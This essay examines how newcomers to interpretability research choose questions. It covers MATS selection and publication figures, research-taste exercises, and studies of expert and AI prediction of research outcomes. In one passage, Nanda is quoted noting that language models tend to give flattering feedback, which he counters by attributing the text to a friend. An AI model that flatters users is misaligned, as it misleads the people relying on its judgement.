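| Application: a small open problem | About 10 hours, at most 16 | About 12 hours, at most 20 |
| Group training, ending in a two-week sprint in pairs | 30 people | About 32 people |
| Full project | 10 people | About 8 people |

*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) again lists about 32 places in the five-week group phase. Between a quarter and a third of participants in that phase go on to a full project. The pass rate for the first step is harder to find, but across all MATS mentors in winter 2023–24 it ranged from 2.6% to 33%.

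In that round, the pairs who got through continued their sprint projects, so the question behind each full project had already held up through two weeks of work. Nanda had also seen the results before he agreed to supervise the rest. A newcomer who commits to a three-month question on the first day has no such evidence. Trying a question for two weeks before committing to it is probably the easiest part of the programme to copy without a mentor.

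Some applicants continued their projects after being rejected at the end of the sprint. Nanda says that in one 2025 round he helped eight to ten of the people he turned down to write papers based on their sprints, and that five found other MATS mentors. According to MATS, Arthur Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take. There is no record of what happened to the other sprint projects.

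Another 14 people joined the winter 2023–24 training as auditors, knowing that they couldn't advance. They could still do the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none of them completed it. They may have had jobs or less reason to finish, and a project can fail for reasons like these that are unrelated to its question.

### What the mentors look for

MATS's *AI Interpretability*, an older guide to its mentors, includes Nanda's fullest list of criteria. He wanted applicants who formed their beliefs by running experiments and who started writing code early. He also wanted them to doubt their own results, explain them clearly and think of experiments that hadn't occurred to him. He much preferred a small, rigorous claim to a fascinating but overconfident one.

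Nanda also admitted to preferring people who were excited by the same research questions as he was, though he advised applicants not to aim for this. His applicants choose their own problem, but many probably choose from the ones he suggests. For one summer round, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About* began with reasoning models, which he thought researchers understood very little. If his fellows' projects do well, it may be partly because their supervisor already cares about the problem.

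Lee Sharkey, another MATS mentor at the time, asked applicants for a project proposal. He thought mentorship worked best when people were driven to pursue their project, which often meant they had chosen it themselves. But he guessed that proposing an original idea would neither help nor hurt an application on average. He was most excited by people who could find good directions for themselves, but he expected most applicants to be worse than him at devising projects that would interest him.

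Most fellows' choices fall between these two arrangements. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly "shaped" a fellow's project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. The retrospective doesn't compare the results of these approaches.

### How many newcomers publish?

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong (45%), a forum without peer review.

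The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in total and 85 didn't reply. About 49 of the respondents had published. This leaves a wide range for the true rate:

- if none of the other 85 had published: 49 ÷ 157 = 31%
- if all of them had: (49 + 85) ÷ 157 = 85%

The true figure is probably below 68%, since people with something to report may be more willing to respond, but the survey can't show how far below.

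In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, and 8% said that MATS had made its quality much higher. These answers are guesses about what people would otherwise have done, and the 78% includes those who said only "possibly".

One respondent planned to work on ideas that connected with other people's research, to avoid write-ups that got a few upvotes and were then forgotten. This is close to the difference between a productive project and an isolated finding. The published results don't include how many alumni had seen others reuse their work, so they can't show how common either outcome was.

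Ten weeks is also often too short to produce a paper. Fellows who continued into a four-month MATS extension in 2024 generally felt that they had only started to build momentum by the end of the main programme. About 75% published their results as a paper, a post or a codebase. They split evenly between those whose output fell below, met and exceeded their own goals. MATS based these findings on surveys of 16 and 18 of the 36 fellows in the extension. Still, the findings suggest that many of these projects would have looked like failures at week ten.

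### Why cohort figures mislead

The most detailed publication figures come from an analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026. It has no named author and appears on a website separate from MATS's own. Someone at MATS or working with it probably produced the analysis, because it uses anonymised applications, mentors' evaluations and internal reviews that an outsider would be unlikely to have. The description of one data problem includes the note "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI system did at least some of the work.

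The analysis's counts are safer to use than its conclusions, because its summaries sometimes contradict its own tables. For example, a 2025 alumni survey by MATS is summarised as showing that respondents named skills less often than connections and credentials, but the table puts research and technical skill first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and professional connections with 24.

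According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 47 of the 75 fellows in cohort 8.1 had at least one publication (63%), compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0 (14%). Cohort 9.0 is newer and has had less time to publish, so these two figures alone don't show that the programme got worse.

Most of the difference is probably due to how much time fellows had to publish. The analysis is based on about six months for the 9.0 fellows, and even that seems too long. Nanda's fellows in that cohort were due to finish their 12 weeks on 27 March 2026, about six weeks before the date of the analysis. Few papers are published within six weeks of the experiments being finished.

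The cohorts also contain different kinds of people. MATS calls the extension to its fifth programme "5.1", and the later ".1" labels seem to follow the same pattern. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants to that extension, partly based on mentors' endorsements and graded research plans. The tracker counts each fellow only under their latest cohort, so the 8.0 row consists mainly of people who didn't continue, and the 8.1 row of people who did.

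Adding the two rows together gives a fairer figure for each programme:

| Programme | Published, main phase only | Published, continued to extension | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – | 14% |

The combined rows are still approximate, because a fellow who returned for a later programme is missing from the earlier one. For the eighth programme, the two rows contain 96 people, close to the 98 scholars that Michala, Filan and Kidd (2025) reported in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*.

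In every programme where some people continued and others didn't, those who continued were more likely to have published. This doesn't show that another four months of work caused the difference, because MATS selected people with promising projects for the extension.

Cohort 8.1's publication rate also depends heavily on when it was counted. In the survey from the third quarter of 2025, 33% of the cohort's 18 respondents reported a publication. By the following spring, the tracker listed publications for 63% of the whole cohort. Successful alumni tend to be more likely to answer surveys like this, which should have made the survey's figure higher. It was lower, most likely because many of the papers weren't out yet.

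Citations have the same problem. Fellows in 5.0 average 42 citations and those in 9.0 about two, but the older papers have had years longer to collect them. A useful comparison would count what each cohort had published by 12 or 24 months after it finished.

### Projects that stopped

EleutherAI, an open research group, published a rare record of projects that ended early. Its 2025 volunteer summer programme had 12 projects, on topics including mechanistic interpretability. According to EleutherAI, two of the projects didn't continue past the first week, and 99 of the 142 participants were still active at the end. At least four papers were accepted at conference workshops, and most of the participants involved had never published.

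At least four of the 12 projects led to a workshop paper, a rough success rate of at least a third. One of the four was about mechanistic interpretability in a broad sense, since it used directions in a model's activations to reduce invented answers. The organisers don't explain why two projects stopped, so it's unclear whether those teams discovered within a few days that their question had a dull answer, which would be a good result, or whether their members stopped replying to messages and learned nothing about the question.

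MATS's records contain only indirect evidence of changed plans. In winter 2023–24, fewer fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start, whereas the number had risen the previous summer. Rocket and colleagues took this as a sign that the winter fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly", which matched their own impression, but they give no count of pivots. Pivoting less may help fellows publish, but some may also have stayed with a publishable question after they stopped learning from it.

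The retrospective records that interpretability featured in 52% of fellows' final presentations and mechanistic interpretability in 37%. MATS considered this too large a share and planned to move places towards other areas of AI safety in the next round. It based that decision on the balance of the field, not on evidence that the interpretability projects had gone badly.

Other programmes publish even less about failure:

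- ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety and ends with a one-week project. In its report on the summer 2026 course, ARENA judges itself on recruitment, skills, community and careers. Participants' average rating of their own interpretability skill rose from 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10, but none of the four criteria concerns what the projects found. An earlier report by ARENA describes the projects of only some participants.
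- LASR Labs has every team work towards a paper. LASR Labs reports three papers at the main NeurIPS conference in 2025 and says that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Without the number of teams that started, the three papers don't give a success rate.
- REMIX, the programme behind the greater-than circuit, had several purposes. Redwood Research wanted research results, but also hoped to find people to hire and to practise running large collaborations. A weak paper could therefore come from a project that Redwood considered worthwhile.

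Programmes can also keep suggesting projects from a research direction after it has been criticised. In the call for its seventh course, ARENA suggested that participants apply the method behind the "Mary" and "John" circuit to other circuits, or improve path patching. By then, Nanda had called circuit-finding for its own sake a fad. The suggestion is still reasonable for a one-week exercise meant to consolidate what people have just learned. Some participants in the 2026 course wanted more time for their projects, and the choice of question would matter more in a longer project.

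### What predicts a mentor's rating?

Publication is a narrow measure, so MATS also asks mentors to rate their fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application features predict those ratings. According to its summary, they explain less than 25% of the variation in each of the three cohorts, but its table gives higher figures for two of them.

Even these figures are probably too high. A regression with *k* features and *n* people will on average explain *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) of the variation even if every feature is random noise. The analysis seems to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others, which gives the last column:

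| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

In cohort 7.0 the features did no better than noise. The later cohorts had extra reviewer scores, including one for research independence, and these may have helped. Most of the variation in all three cohorts remains unexplained. The analysis suggests that much of it depends on the mentor and the project, but doesn't test either.

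Mentors rate fellows on skill in the research area, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. None of these ratings directly measures whether the fellow worked on a good question. The ratings are also closely correlated, with a single factor accounting for 60–70% of the variation, which suggests that mentors form one overall impression that influences every rating.

The analysis also found that a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors later rated them, and it recommends giving the test less weight. This may be a mistake. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. If nearly everyone who gets in can code well, the remaining differences in coding may not predict much, even though coding is essential to the work. Similarly, if a mentor turns down every weak question, question quality might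 hardly predict success among the projects that remain.

In 2026 MATS introduced a central score, in which language models graded applicants' research, technical and soft skills. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of Nanda's trainees through this process, which gives a small test of whether different selectors agree. Five of the nine who passed (56%) later appeared on at least one research group's list of people it wanted, as did eight of the fourteen who failed (57%).

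The central score did not predict which of these trainees a mentor would want. But with so few people, the true rate for those who failed could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Nanda runs a separate process, so some of the eight may have been his choices. In that case, the result mainly shows that his criteria differ from those used for the central score. At MATS, applicants for empirical research who pass the general application also take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill.

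### Comparing kinds of question

None of these records compares outcomes by the type of question a newcomer chose. A programme could make that comparison by recording each project's question and who proposed it at the start, then every change of direction and the reason for it. A year or two later, someone outside the programme could check whether the finding held on other models and whether anyone had used it.

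SPAR, which matches newcomers with mentors for research projects, publishes a list of planned projects. The spring 2026 list has 137, many tagged by topic, including mechanistic interpretability. If SPAR added what became of each one, it could calculate a success rate that includes the projects nobody wrote up.

A useful comparison would need many projects. In the earlier invented example, extensions of published papers succeeded 10% of the time and investigations of odd behaviour 20%. A researcher would need about 200 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, working across all areas of AI safety, so a single programme would take many years to collect enough full projects. Several programmes could collect enough sooner by recording the same few facts and pooling them.

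Nanda may already have better data in the projects people have sent him as applications. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS, but many more people have applied. Their projects all had similar time limits, the applicants chose the questions, and he received the failures as well as the successes. Someone could sort several rounds of applications by type of question and have reviewers who don't know Nanda's decisions judge what each project found. This can show which kinds of question tend to teach a beginner something in the first two days, though 12 to 20 hours is too short to show whether a finding will last.

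## How research taste is taught and tested

Researchers need research taste to decide whether to follow up an odd result, drop a circuit or take on a question. Several mentors think people can learn it and have published exercises to help. MATS has also tried to measure it in applicants. Researchers know much less about whether the exercises work, or whether people with a reputation for good taste can tell which ideas will succeed.

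### Three definitions

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, one of Nanda's mentors at Anthropic, defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda uses the word more broadly, for every judgement in a project that has no obvious right answer. His definition also includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and finding the one claim in messy results that is worth reporting.

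MATS defines research taste about as broadly as Nanda does. Its definition includes judging which assumptions to test, how to measure progress and when to change direction, and it adds judging whether the work might do harm by making AI more capable.

A student who runs well-controlled experiments on a dull question has some taste by Nanda's definition but very little by Olah's. Some of what looks like intuition is ordinary knowledge. A mentor who immediately dismisses a strange result may simply know that the first token's activations are often abnormally large, a fact that a beginner can learn quickly.

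### Why it takes so long

Feedback on a choice of question is unreliable as well as slow, because good ideas often fail and bad ones sometimes get lucky.

If 40% of a good chooser's projects succeed, compared with 20% of a poor chooser's, then after ten projects the good chooser will average four successes and the poor chooser two. But the poor chooser has a 12% chance of getting four or more, and the good chooser has a 17% chance of getting two or fewer. At four projects a year, collecting even this much evidence takes two and a half years.

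Olah's exercises are mostly ways to get feedback on many more ideas without testing them. He accepts that this feedback is less reliable than a real test. A mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, but testing all ten might take a year.

### The exercises

The first four exercises need a mentor or a stack of papers, and the last two need only a notebook.

1. **Rate ideas.** The learner lists some research ideas and scores each from 1 to 10. A mentor then scores them without seeing the learner's numbers, and the two discuss the largest differences. Olah asks only for the mentor's scores, but a learner who writes theirs down first can't later pretend to have agreed all along.
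2. **Predict the mentor's answer.** Before asking "Should I run this experiment or that one?", the learner writes down what they expect the mentor to say and why. Nanda considers the wrong predictions especially valuable, because they point to something the mentor knows and the learner doesn't.
3. **Paraphrase the reasons.** The learner repeats the mentor's argument in their own words, asks what is missing and tries again. Nanda calls this one of his most effective ways of learning from people.
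4. **Predict a paper.** The learner reads only the motivation and writes down the experiment they would run. They then read the method and guess the results. Nanda warns that published papers are a biased sample and that even great ones contain choices nobody made for a good reason.
5. **Watch other people test your ideas.** A researcher who brainstorms regularly will have far more ideas than they can try. When another group publishes one of them, Olah suggests comparing the result with what the researcher had expected.
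6. **Review each sprint.** The learner asks whether a success or failure came from luck, from how well they carried out the work, or from a decision. Only the last of these says much about taste.

Olah also recommends asking researchers why they work on their problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that others ignored. Rachel Prudden, one of his readers, proposed the quicker check of imagining that another group has just published the paper you plan to write and asking whether you would be excited to read it.

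### Five ideas and two sets of scores

Here is an invented example of the rating exercise:

| Idea | Learner | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Test a published politeness vector on a second model | 3 | 7 |
| Explain why a reasoning model sometimes finds the right answer and then abandons it | 8 | 4 |
| Describe every attention head in one layer of GPT-2 Small | 7 | 3 |
| Train a probe to detect that a chat model is about to switch languages | 5 | 5 |
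| Check whether a model's activations show that it has noticed a typo | 6 | 7 |

The learner first guesses that the mentor likes the politeness vector because it is easy, but the mentor says it takes a day and either result would be worth knowing. The learner paraphrases this as "score an idea by what I'll know at the end". That also explains the low score for the attention heads, since a description of 12 heads wouldn't answer any particular question. The learner had been giving points for ambition, and correcting this accounts for two of the three big disagreements.

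The mentor gave the reasoning model a 4 because they suspect it changes its answer at random, which would leave nothing to explain. This is a factual claim, so the learner can test it instead of accepting it. The learner gives the model 200 maths problems, finds 12 on which it reaches the right answer and then abandons it, and reruns each of these ten times. On nine of the 12, the model abandons the right answer in at least seven of the ten reruns, so something about those problems seems to cause it. If the model had usually kept the right answer, the mentor would probably have been right.

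The learner takes this result back to the mentor, who raises the score to 7. Both have improved their judgement with an afternoon's work, which wouldn't have happened if the learner had copied the mentor's original score.

### What programmes add

Programmes make people do some of this on a schedule. In winter 2023–24, MATS required every fellow to write a research plan halfway through the programme that described a risk from AI, explained how the research would reduce it and listed specific tasks. Former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Writing a plan makes someone state why a question matters before they know the answer. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher quoted in *Research Taste Exercises*, writes something similar whenever he commits more than a month to a project, and includes what he expects to find.

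MATS also employs research managers, who meet regularly with fellows to discuss their progress and obstacles. Fellows may admit problems to a manager that they would hide from a mentor, whose opinion affects whether they can stay on. The median fellow thought this support helped them accomplish 10% more. But 40% of mentors who worked with a manager suggested the manager could use more research experience, so managers may be better at keeping a project moving than at judging whether its research question is a good one.

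Sprints add deadlines, which force people to practise deciding whether to continue.

MATS asked the same fellows to rate their own research taste at the start and end of the programme. A score of 1 meant needing significant guidance, and 8 meant typically being able to find and pursue fruitful directions alone. The average rose by 1.35 points. This is weak evidence that the programme taught taste, because there was no comparison group and people tend to believe they have improved at something after spending ten weeks on it.

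### Ignoring taste, or ignoring the mentor

Nanda advises newcomers to borrow a question at first, which lets them put off the hardest part of taste. Olah similarly warns them against looking for the perfect problem before starting hands-on work. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which teaches them about an area without committing them to it.

Other researchers distrust mentors' judgment. Christian Szegedy wrote in reply to Olah that most of his own mistakes came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and that people had at first dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers at all, since graduate school is the one place where students can fail as often as they need to.

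A more serious worry is that the exercises teach people to imitate. Someone who practises predicting a mentor's scores will get better at predicting the mentor, but that amounts to good taste only if the mentor is right. In early 2023, a newcomer who had perfectly learned Nanda's preferences would have recommended algorithmic toy problems to beginners, which Nanda called a fad about two years later.

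Olah suggests finding a group of researchers with different taste and trying to state the strongest version of their view. A learner can also show the same five ideas to two mentors. Where the mentors disagree, at least one is wrong or they want different things from research, and it is useful to find out which.

### The MATS taste test

In 2026 MATS gave applicants for empirical research a written exercise called the nanobot scenario, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports how 393 of them did. It is part of the same unsigned analysis as the publication figures in the previous section.

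MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* checks whether the scores predicted who would be "ranked", meaning that at least one research group put them on its list of people it wanted. Being ranked isn't the same as getting an offer.

| Grade | Applicants | Average score | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
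| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test distinguished ranked from unranked applicants only modestly. In a pair with one of each, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. MATS's central score did about equally well on the same people (62%).

The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, so using both should help. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the taste test raised the figure from 62% to 67%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from just below zero to 9.5 points, so the true gain could be zero.

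The test may also have influenced the choices it seemed to predict. According to the analysis, research groups "looked past the score" of applicants flagged for misusing AI, which implies they could see the results when they made their lists. The groups had also chosen whether to use the test. Applicants who took it had stronger applications on average, and 26% of them were ranked, compared with 11% of those who didn't take it.

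A bigger limitation is that an applicant's ranking isn't evidence of good taste. The programme had only just begun when the analysis was written, so nobody could compare the scores with the fellows' research. At best, the test showed that an applicant's judgement resembled the selectors' judgement, and imitation would produce the same result.

The last row of the table may matter most for future tests. The flagged applicants scored as highly as the best honest group, so a language model could apparently write an answer that graders thought showed excellent taste. Some of the 55 people in the top group may also have used a language model without anyone noticing.

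### Can experts tell which ideas will work?

The rating exercise assumes that an experienced researcher's opinion of an untested idea is informative. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks.

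Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. Most had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues then picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, and those experts scored 60.0%. That isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five people tossing coins for nine pairs would get about 69% right on average.

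The experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than chance would produce. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide what the majority is. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematically complex method did worse, a mistake that beginners could learn to watch for.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs, getting seven more right than the experts' majority vote, though with so few pairs the true difference could be much smaller or larger. It scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, which is a more reliable result. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%.

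Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached a similar figure with a much smaller model. Trained on pairs from public leaderboards, the model chose the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that also explained its choices scored 71.35%. The explanations might help someone learning research taste more than the extra accuracy would, provided they describe the real reasons one method won.

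These results suggest that published research contains patterns that help to predict success, and that experts don't automatically learn them. They are much weaker evidence about mentors in interpretability. Choosing the method with the higher score is different from deciding whether the score was worth improving, as Google DeepMind's experience with SAEs showed. Wen and colleagues also filtered out papers about "understanding", which presumably removed most interpretability research. A mentor's most useful comment is often that someone has already done the project or that it needs too much compute, and comparing two finished methods can't test that kind of judgment.

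Opinions of untested ideas have another weakness. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some by other experts and some by a language model. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and reviewers then scored the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average scores for effectiveness:

| Source of the idea | Before the work | After the work |
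|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human expert | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The language model's ideas were rated clearly higher than the human ideas as written proposals, but they lost that advantage once someone tried them. The average rating of the human ideas barely changed, although large errors in rating individual ideas could have cancelled out. This gives beginners reason to be especially wary of a project proposal that a chatbot has made sound convincing.

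### What careers in science show about mentors

Studies of mentorship look at whole careers, which are a better measure of taste than a single prediction. But this makes causes harder to identify, mainly because good students seek out good mentors. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to account for this using data on 37,157 scientists. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize, and they studied students who had graduated before the prize.

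Students of the future winners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves, or 2.1 times after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences. But for about ten years after graduating, these students published less than the comparison group and received fewer citations (28 a year, compared with 37). A programme that judges its mentors by what fellows publish within a year could easily favour the wrong mentors.

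In Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020), Uzzi attributes the effect to tacit knowledge, such as how a mentor comes up with research questions. This is close to what Nanda and Olah mean by taste, but the researchers inferred that mentors passed it on and didn't observe it happening. Some students may have arrived with good taste, having recognised exceptional work before the prize committees did. Prizewinners may also be good at getting their former students nominated.

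The same data bear on the worry about imitation, since students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students and found that a moderate distance was best. The most successful students often began with one of their mentor's secondary interests and gradually developed their own. But the study included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it missed anyone who worked independently and soon had to leave science. It also shares an author, Yifang Ma, with the earlier study.

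Having more than one mentor seems to help too. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) measured success by how many PhD students a scientist later supervised, and found that scientists who had several supervisors did better than those who had one. Those whose supervisors came from different areas were more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that those who combined ideas from different mentors tended to succeed.

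Applying any of this to a project that lasts a few weeks is a stretch, but it fits the advice to borrow a question at first and become more independent later. It also suggests asking a mentor for a question at the edge of their interests, where they know enough to help but haven't already decided what the answer should be.

A researcher's fame is a poor guide to how well they will teach. Nanda said in an 80,000 Hours interview that managing people is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they have no time.

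### When an AI agent can run the experiment

In the same mid-2025 interview, Nanda said that language models were bad at expert work but good at junior-level work, which made it much easier to enter a field. He recommended asking a model to write questions about a paper, or summarising the paper to the model and asking what the summary got wrong. Models' feedback tends to be flattering, so he suggested telling them that a friend wrote the text and wants brutally honest criticism.

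By late 2026, agents could do much more of a first project by themselves. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language processing. Each model proposed sets of five small experiments, predicted their results and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to run every experiment, with a limit of 45 minutes on one GPU, so that the rankings could be checked against the results.

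The agents proposed 415 experiments, each about the size of a beginner's throwaway project. Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges found 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, all four of the larger models began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The agents were worse at choosing. Their top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first one the agent had written down. All the judges were AI models, and two of the three auditors were also being tested, so the study partly measured one model's taste against another's.

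*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. The models often found the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same specific approach. They reached only 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in real papers. A good idea that everyone else had missed could also score badly on this measure, but experts who didn't know which proposals were AI-written gave the lowest ratings to the ideas that no human paper shared. The AI proposals came closest to the human ones in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

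Clear writing, working code and a long list of plausible experiments are no longer signs that a beginner's project is going well, because an agent can supply all three. Beginners need to learn to pick one experiment from the list and to notice when a result doesn't answer the question. Kanke found that experiments by the smaller model GPT-6 Luna were sound as often as those by GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments gave informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's.

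Agents could also help people learn taste faster. A learner could ask an agent for five experiment ideas, rank them and predict each result, then check those judgements after the agent has run them all. The learner could test dozens of judgements in a month this way, where a beginner used to test a handful. They would still have to read the code, because otherwise the agent's mistakes would teach them false lessons, and a person should judge which results were worth having. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves taste. It would mainly train the broad kind of taste that Nanda describes, since a 45-minute experiment can't show whether a question will still matter in two years.
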